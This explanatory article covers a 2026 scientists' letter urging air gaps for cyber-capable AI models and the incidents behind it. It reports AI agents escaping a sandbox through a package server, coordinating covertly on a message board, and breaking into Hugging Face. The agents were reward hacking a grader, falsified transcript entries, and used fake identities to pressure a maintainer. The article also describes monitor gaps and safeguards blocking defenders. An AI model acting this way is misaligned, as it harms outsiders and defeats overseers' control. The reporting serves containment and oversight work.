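# The October 2026 scientists' letter on air-gapping cyber-capable AI models

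## Cyber-capable AI models, sandboxes and air gaps

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They asked organizations to keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default, and called for an international body to set containment standards and record failures. In the preceding months, several organizations had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and gained access to other organizations' computers.

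### Agents and vulnerabilities

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. This loop can run for hours with nobody watching. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the cyber agencies of five countries define agentic AI similarly, as systems that read a situation, decide and act, often with no person continuously involved. The harness is the software around the model that plans the steps and provides the tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, stresses that the capability comes from this whole system, not the model alone. The harness is also one of the places where an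 organization controls what the agent can access.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. For example, a login page might expect a name of at most 50 characters but never check the length. A longer name then overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may get the machine to run them as instructions. Finding the vulnerability means noticing the missing check, and exploiting it means writing an input that takes control of the machine. An intrusion into a company usually involves several such steps, such as getting into one machine, stealing a password, and then reaching the machine the attacker is after. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about has no fix and is called a zero-day.

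Models were finding zero-days well before 2026. A Berkeley team used the models of spring 2025 to find 15 in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 that summer, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Chris Meserole, who gave this testimony to a US House subcommittee, directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large AI developers as members.

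### Why testers switch the safeguards off

This skill helps attackers, but it also helps defenders, who can find and repair flaws first. Developers therefore want to know how much of it a model has before they release the model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

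Developers train commercial AI models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. A test with these safeguards running would partly measure the safeguards, and an attacker who got around them would have a model that behaves differently from the one tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), therefore disables the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it also gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it, and such choices were common practice in the field. As a result, models are least restrained while testers are asking them to attack something.

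A "cyber-capable" model here means one able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. There is no agreed point at which a model becomes cyber-capable. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes a clear threshold as inherently hard to set because defenders keep patching old flaws while new ones appear. The scientists' letter gives no numerical threshold either.

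### How capable the models are

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest measurement, dated 1 December 2026. The two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks, that AISI has made. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate account systems for the corporate, management and research departments. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no login, and has to recover the scrambled password of the research department's chief administrator. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path.

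The range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to what it detected. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most companies use. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can get through a well-maintained network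 unaided when no one is responding to alerts, but much weaker evidence about a network with a security team on duty.

Models have also improved a lot at finding flaws in real software, but their success there is less complete. The testing firm Irregular has models look for zero-days in actual products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on "Easy" challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on "Hard" ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The older model did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. According to the advisory firm Sibenco, the summer's incidents at Anthropic and Meta and a second one at OpenAI all arose in Irregular's test environment.

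Sources disagree about whether AI cyber capabilities jumped in 2026 or stayed on trend. Meserole told Congress that the new models were on trend, relying mainly on a software engineering test on which Anthropic's Mythos scored 93%, when forecasters had expected 87% by early 2026. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so it could not show a much larger jump. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a measure without that limit, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. They also solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the institute could not tell how far above the trend they were.

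### Four degrees of isolation

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. It is often a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on another computer. Sandboxes differ most in which outside connections they leave open.

An AI agent with open internet access can look up information and also contact people. AISI's agents had this access in July 2026. Virtual machines were used to isolate them from the institute's own systems, and this worked. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting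 harm.

An approved list restricts an AI model to vetted sites, but the model can still do whatever those sites permit. If one allows public posts, the model can leave messages for other agents. At AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. GitHub is an obvious site to include on a programmer's approved list, and a list that included it would not by itself have stopped those messages.

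In a sandbox with one guarded connection, a program called a proxy relays permitted traffic and drops the rest. An AI model inside may trick the proxy, or it may learn about the outside from information it can see within the sandbox. AISI tested the second possibility by closing all outside access except internal proxies to language models and telling an agent called OpenClaw to explore. From names in the network settings and security certificates, among other traces, the agent worked out which organization was running it, its operator's full name, part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of past research. This was not an escape, but the information would be useful to anyone planning one. Tricking the proxy is the graver risk, because a proxy is software, and cyber-capable models are good at finding flaws in software. After OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and into the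 AI platform Hugging Face, experts said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that standard restrictions might no longer suffice for the strongest models.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so staff must load everything the model will need beforehand, which is much of the burden of using one. Staff still carry software and data in and results out by hand. If someone takes out code that the model wrote and runs it on a connected machine, the model's work has reached the outside. The gap may also be less complete than its builders think. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found new paths to the internet.

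The letter describes airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet", which is looser than the definition engineers use. A machine could meet that description and still share an internal network with the rest of the company.

### Testing, internal use and sale

How an air gap would work in practice depends on what the organization is doing with the model. For a test, the testers build a closed network, put targets and tools inside, and start the agent there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* covers only testing and expressly excludes systems in everyday operation.

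A company's staff may want a model to work on the company's own code and research, so it needs access to internal systems. Cutting the internet connection protects outsiders, but the model can still reach those internal systems. The model may also be less finished than those released to customers, since OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

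Air gaps are hardest to apply to models sold online, because customers reach them through the internet and a literal air gap would end the service. A seller can keep the agent's tools offline while the model answers over a connection, or can restrict the strongest abilities to vetted security professionals, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Otherwise it has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through Astra's safeguards.

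A developer's air gap does not contain models that other companies publish for anyone to download. AISI found that the best of these, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind frontier models in cyber skill, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier measurements.

### Alignment and containment

Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, so that its behavior is predictable. Containment covers the technical and organizational measures that limit what a model can reach and do, whatever it attempts. Isolation is one such measure. ASD also advises testers to use narrow permissions, passwords that expire quickly and a rehearsed emergency shutdown.

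GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small Australian case that illustrates the difference between alignment and containment. Without its user's approval, an AI assistant trying to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. A better-aligned assistant would have done neither, while better containment would have restricted the assistant to its own user's bookings, so its attempt to remove the other customer would have failed.

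AISI's testers had relied on alignment without quite deciding to. They never told the agents to leave real people alone, because the instruction had not clearly seemed necessary with earlier alignment-trained models. The institute has since concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its bounds. The scientists' letter treats the summer's breaches as failures of both alignment and containment.

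### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, by Meserole's account the first model to complete every task in the hacking test CyBench.
- 30 April: AISI publishes its evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- May: Agencies of five countries issue joint advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).
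- 22 June: The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months, as the law firm blog Alston Privacy reported.
- Week of 20 July: OpenAI discloses that two of its models broke into Hugging Face.
- 28 July: AISI detects its agents' unsanctioned actions and stops the tests.
- 29 July: OpenAI updates its disclosure; Alspach reports a total of four compromised services.
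- 4 August: AISI makes its own incident public.
- 18 August: Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that members of Congress are demanding urgent action.
- 1 October: AISI announces that it can resume most testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
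- 13 October: The scientists publish their letter, and Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, covers it the same day.
- 23 October: OpenAI describes its offline training and test environments.
- 12 November: The Australian Signals Directorate publishes its guidance on AI testing environments.
- 1 December: AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy.

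## What the letter says and who signed it

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* consists of two paragraphs of reasoning, three recommendations and a list of signatories. It names no company or specific incident, saying only that "multiple organizations" have disclosed security failures in which their AI models escaped weak sandboxes and compromised outsiders' systems. The companies were already publicly known. On the morning of publication, The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as companies whose models had hacked other organizations.

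### Two readings of the breaches

The signatories describe two ways to view the breaches. One is as evidence that alignment is important, because developers need models that operate predictably. The other is as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger sandboxes and procedures would have prevented.

Someone who accepts only the alignment view will expect a capable model with the wrong aims to get past any containment engineers build, and will focus on training. Someone who accepts only the security view will see little new in engineers running dangerous software on a poorly isolated network, a problem that has had remedies for decades. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributes the incidents mainly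 to engineering failures.

The scientists want both remedies, along with more research on AI safety. They give little argument for the combination, but AISI's July tests fit it well. The sandbox held, and the agents caused trouble through internet access that testers had given them. Better-aligned agents would have helped, but a stronger sandbox would not have unless it cut off that access. The case for stronger containment is clearer at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents reached only after getting past network restrictions.

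The letter's first paragraph ends with the signatories' forecast that, unless organizations immediately change how they develop and deploy AI, such incidents will continue and later ones will be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". The prediction that incidents would continue had support by October, because companies had gone on disclosing breaches after July, but the letter gives no figures to support the prediction of greater damage. Agents had at least tried to get into public institutions. Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) mentions attempted hacks of US government websites among OpenAI's incidents, and The Canadian Press mentions a failed attempt on the website of Library and Archives Canada. Neither news agency described damage to critical infrastructure such as power stations or hospitals.

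### The three recommendations

The scientists recommend the following:

1. Every organization that develops, deploys or tests cyber-capable models should put "high-assurance containment systems" in place immediately. It should be cautious and "initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models".
2. An international body should standardize, "for the public good", best practices for alignment and for containment methods that give a model more access to the outside than an air gap does, such as an internet connection. Whoever sets it up should consult governments and a wide range of AI and cybersecurity experts. The body should also "record and track containment failures".
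3. Security incidents involving a containment failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public", for the sake of both learning and accountability.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told Nichols that the scientists were concerned about models breaking containment during testing. The first recommendation also covers development and deployment, where a company's staff or customers use a model every day and an air gap is much less practical. The wording exempts neither staff nor customers, although the word "default" leaves room for exceptions.

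"High-assurance" is a term from security engineering, where assurance means the grounds for believing that a protection works. A developer who installs a strict firewall gains some assurance by also paying outsiders to attack it for a month and examining every route through it. The signatories do not specify how much evidence is enough or who should judge it. Air gaps are attractive partly because an engineer can check that a machine has no outside connection more easily than that a proxy has no exploitable flaw, although even this check can fail, as OpenAI learned from its offline environments.

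The second recommendation is to "establish" a body, but the letter does not specify who would found it, fund it or give it its mandate. Governments are mentioned only as parties to consult. The body's technical task, which is narrower than general AI safety, would be to work out how organizations can give models more access than an air gap allows without another round of breaches.

The scientists switch from "should" to "must" in the third recommendation, but the letter doesn't name anyone who could impose this duty to report. It also sets no deadline, and "eventually" could mean a month or ten years. The letter doesn't define a containment failure either. Under a narrow definition, AISI would have had nothing to report in July, because its agents did not bypass a sandbox.

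### Air-gapped and connected models

The signatories propose the air gap as a starting point. In their second paragraph, they tie it to "the short term" and treat it as one of several strong sandboxing mechanisms. They make it the default only in the first recommendation.

The letter's default would allow exceptions, unlike a ban, but unlike ordinary advice, it would require testers to justify leaving the internet connection open. Before the breaches, an open connection was normal practice. The letter does not say who would review the justifications, and until the international body is created, each organization would presumably decide on its own exceptions.

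The letter also sets no date or test for ending the default. The most natural reading is that organizations would move away from air gaps as the body standardizes methods that make wider access acceptable. That could happen at different times for different uses, since a method good enough for a model that reads documentation online might be far too weak for one that attacks practice targets.

A different rule applies to "all internet-connected AI models", whether or not they can hack. The range of actions that their containment systems permit must match people's "currently limited ability to predict" that the model will not cause a security failure. For example, if the developers of an agent that maintains a company's website can predict only that it will read web pages sensibly, the containment system should let it fetch pages and do nothing else. Before they let it log in to outside services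 or post in public, they need evidence of how it behaves when a task is going badly and a forbidden shortcut is available. They can permit more actions as the evidence improves.

The air gap can be understood as the strictest case of this rule. A wrong prediction about a cyber-capable model may lead to serious harm, and the summer's breaches had shown how poor the predictions were, so the model is allowed no outside actions. Alignment and containment are therefore directly linked, because a developer who can show that a model behaves predictably has a case for a looser sandbox.

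The letter mentions misaligned goals only as an example of why a prediction might fail. An agent might also make an honest mistake, such as taking a real company's server for part of the exercise. Whatever the cause, the rule is hard to apply because it requires people to weigh permissions against predictability, which has no accepted scale. Test runs are a weak guide when failures are uncommon. In AISI's tests, about 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, a tester who watched only 12 runs would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The signatories concede that finding the balance is "a significant challenge" and ask AI and security researchers to work on it together.

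### Where press accounts depart from the text

Reuters also attributed to the letter the views that voluntary industry commitments were not enough and that advanced models should be subject to independent oversight. Neither statement appears in the three recommendations or the two paragraphs before them. The duty to report incidents comes closest to the first, since a company could not opt out of it. The international body comes closest to the second, but the scientists did not describe it as independent or give it anyone to supervise. A company could voluntarily follow all of the first recommendation without outside checks.

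Reuters may have got the two positions from a signatory or from press material. The letter's page lists media contacts, and Lie, for one, was giving interviews. Some signatories certainly held similar views. The University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* reports that Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist there, had argued in September for sharing more information about threats and letting researchers probe powerful models before attackers do. Reuters also contrasted the letter with the voluntary White House accord that six companies had signed a month earlier, which is a fair contrast for a reporter to draw. But the claim that the signatories as a group rejected voluntary commitments rests on Reuters' reporting, not on the letter's wording.

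Headlines described a more powerful body than the scientists proposed. Reuters wrote in its headline that the body would "enforce" safety standards, and Nichols called it an "international AI regulator". A regulator can normally inspect, license, fine or forbid, but the body proposed in the letter would standardize best practices and keep records. Reuters also limited the body's registry to "significant" security incidents, whereas the scientists set no minimum severity.

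The phrase "until they are proven safe" comes from the headline of dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). The headline refers to AI models in general, though the article's first sentence specifies cyber-capable ones. It also adds an end point that the scientists never set. Requiring proof of safety would let developers connect almost no models. It would be a much stricter standard than any in the letter, which calls for balancing connected models' permissions against predictions that the scientists admit are limited.

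A French headline made a similar error. *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques*, on the programming site Developpez.com, says the scientists demand that "the models" be disconnected from the internet immediately. "Immediately" is defensible, because the letter asks for high-assurance containment at once and for air gaps as the initial default. But the headline omits the qualifiers "cyber-capable" and "default", and without them the demand would cover every chatbot. Kervin (2026) kept both in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, describing hacking-capable models that would be offline by default.

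Europa Press erred in the other direction, making the letter seem milder than it was. Its article covers the balancing rule, which most other coverage left out, and mentions isolation from the internet as a short-term measure. But it does not mention that an air gap should be the default for cyber-capable models.

### Drafting and signatories

The letter's heading attributes it to "the Scientific Community" and names no sponsoring organization. Lie told Nichols that "we" drafted it "after talking with people across both the AI and security communities". The published interview does not name the other drafters. Those conversations may explain why the letter opens by describing the breaches both as a lapse in standard practice, a view security researchers could sign, and as a reason for alignment work, which AI researchers could support.

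Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Bengio, who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, drew most of the headlines. Both had signed many earlier open letters about the dangers of AI, including warnings of human extinction and a call to ban superintelligence, so signing this one was not a change of view. This letter is much narrower, with nothing about extinction and no request that anyone stop building more capable models.

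Several signatories also have roles in Canadian AI policy. According to The Canadian Press, Papernot and Catherine Régis co-lead the research program at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had recently joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's new AI advisory council. They signed as scientists, and their signatures do not commit the institute or the council, but their roles allow them to raise the proposals directly with people who advise the government.

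Accounts give different numbers of signatories, most likely because people were still signing. Reuters reported around 400 people from 34 countries on 13 October, and Europa Press reported 415 a day later. The letter's own page, dated only October 2026, lists 420, which is probably a later count. This longer list may cover a different number of countries.

The list is alphabetical, and its first 119 names, from Nael Abu-Ghazaleh to Joshua Garcia, give a fair idea of where the signatories work:

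| Country of institution | Signatories among the first 119 |
|---|---|
| United States | 41 |
| Canada | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 9 |
| France | 7 |
| Belgium, Germany, Italy, Sweden | 5 each |
| Hungary, Singapore, Spain | 3 each |
| Austria, Chile, Netherlands, Norway | 2 each |
| Eleven others, including China and India | 1 each |

Institutions in Europe account for 54 of the 119, more than those in the United States. The alphabetical sample is biased because surnames common in some countries cluster late in the alphabet. It probably understates Canada's share, as Canadian institutions account for 12% of the sample, while Nichols counted nearly 70 Canadians overall, or about one signatory in six. Part of the difference may come from Canadians who work abroad, since the list gives the country of each signatory's institution, not their nationality.

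Of the 119 signatories in the same sample, 98 are professors. Carnegie Mellon University has the most signatories, with seven, and the University of Toronto has five. None of the 119 lists a large AI developer as an affiliation.

The list rarely includes departments, so an exact count by field isn't possible, but both communities Lie mentioned are well represented. The security and privacy researchers include the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford, David Basin of ETH Zurich and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. The AI researchers include Yejin Choi of Stanford, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. A few signatories work in other fields, such as the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik and the legal scholar Paul De Hert. The security researchers matter for the letter's credibility because they are better placed than machine-learning researchers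 to judge whether a sandbox setup was negligent by their profession's standards.

### Two industry letters from the same summer

The scientists' letter is easy to confuse with a 27 August industry letter on AI and cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in the August letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. They called for collective action to secure critical infrastructure. The industry letter was about attacks by criminals and other outsiders, while the scientists' letter was about models escaping from the organizations running them. Those organizations included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also signed the industry letter.

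"Pacing the Frontier", a statement by AI company staff, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A day later, *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (张, 2026) reported 1,178. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

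Fortune (2026) reported that the statement followed the Hugging Face breach, but it was about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The staff saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. They wanted a slowdown to be possible but did not call for one yet.

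The staff and the scientists both based their arguments on people's limited understanding of what models will do, and both wanted international arrangements. The staff asked a government to prepare for an acceleration that might come, while the scientists asked organizations to immediately change how they run the models they already have. An organization could adopt the scientists' air gap without waiting for its competitors. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines and a signatory of the July statement, hoped laboratories would show some of the same initiative on pacing. According to 张, he wanted them to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government stepped in.

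## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

The best documented of the breaches behind the scientists' letter took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

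### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers.

The agents in the attack ran on two models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% used an unreleased research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never intended to release it.

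The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, which was online so that it could download them. All the agents shared this server, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent with an unsolvable task usually kept looking for some other way to get a passing score.

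### How the attack unfolded

Agents had been misusing the package server since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes on the server and added their own, and it became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. A month later they gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July.

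Agents were back on the internet within a day. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task posted a request for help on the rebuilt server, and others soon joined in. On 9 July, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed on the internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's system.

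Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred from it that the grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped that test runs stored on Hugging Face would show them how to fool that check. OpenAI notes in its summary that most agents already had the correct flag, which partly supports this version. OpenAI's grader did not perform the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag, without breaking into Hugging Face.

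Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had already shrunk. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know which, so luck may have limited the attack as much as defence did.

Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

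### What the published numbers count

Hugging Face initially reported "more than 17,000 recorded events" in the attackers' log, and later put the total at about 17,600 actions in its timeline. Each action is a single step, such as one command, not a separate attack.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. Agents took 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, before they got into Hugging Face's servers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* correctly spreads the total over four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* wrongly fits all 17,600 into the shorter period.

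An agent in the published counts is one run of a model on one task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 used the message board, according to Wijk and colleagues, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, a different measure from Hugging Face's count of actions.

### What the agents reached

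Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also copied some private data into public datasets. One agent modified a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

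Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its own software packages were clean. On 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It also brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The breach caused real disruption, but someone with the same access who wanted to cause damage could have done far more.

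Sources disagree about how many other services were affected. The Decoder reports compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, while Alspach counted four services in all. OpenAI's August report describes two in detail, the application on Modal and a user's account at an unnamed storage company. At OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

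### Would an air gap have prevented it?

OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was isolated. The agents got out through the package server, using previously unknown flaws.

An air gap around both the sandbox and the package server would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because an agent that took over the server would have found no connection to the outside. Isolating only the sandbox would have achieved very little, because OpenAI had already denied the sandbox a direct connection. In early May, the company could truthfully have said that its test machines were disconnected from the internet. Anyone who follows the letter's first recommendation therefore has to check both the test machines and every system they can reach.

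An air gap would have protected OpenAI's own systems less well. Agents gained administrator rights over the package server from inside the network, and they could have kept exchanging messages there without the internet. They fetched material from outside the network for the later attack on the research cluster, so an air gap would at least have made that attack harder.

### Would better alignment have prevented it?

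Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI classifies their behavior as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. The company traces this partly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the program and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

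The agents' written reasoning shows that some identified the attack as out of bounds. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it wanted the solution. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

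If every agent had stayed within its task, the breach would not have happened, no matter how weak the sandbox was. But with so many agents running at once, even very good behavior might not have prevented it. If 99.9% of 20,000 agents stay within bounds, 20 do not. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the login tokens and shared them with the rest.

Clearer instructions might also have helped. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. The result is preliminary and does not show that the model's aims had improved. But telling an agent where to stop takes little effort and, unlike adding a classifier, need not reduce the hacking skill that ExploitGym is meant to measure.

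OpenAI could also have removed the unsolvable tasks, which would have taken away much of the motive. But nobody can always tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and testers need hard tasks to find the limits of a model's skill.

### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and almost twelve days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, which ran over a weekend, after about two and a half days, with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts.

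OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
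| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

People often mishandled the information they had. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI also failed at first to connect its own tests with the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

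OpenAI had a better tool, a chain-of-thought monitor, but was not using it on these tests. This kind of monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flags signs of misbehavior. OpenAI found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar misbehavior.

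Better monitoring would probably have prevented the breach only if staff had also been under orders to stop a suspicious test before investigating it. On 19 July, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of an underlying machine after the alert had sounded but before OpenAI began stopping the tests.

Monitors that rely on a record of the agents' actions can also be misled if the agents falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the monitors use a different record.

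When Hugging Face's defenders asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The defenders used GLM-5.2 instead, which they could run on their own computers.

### What OpenAI changed

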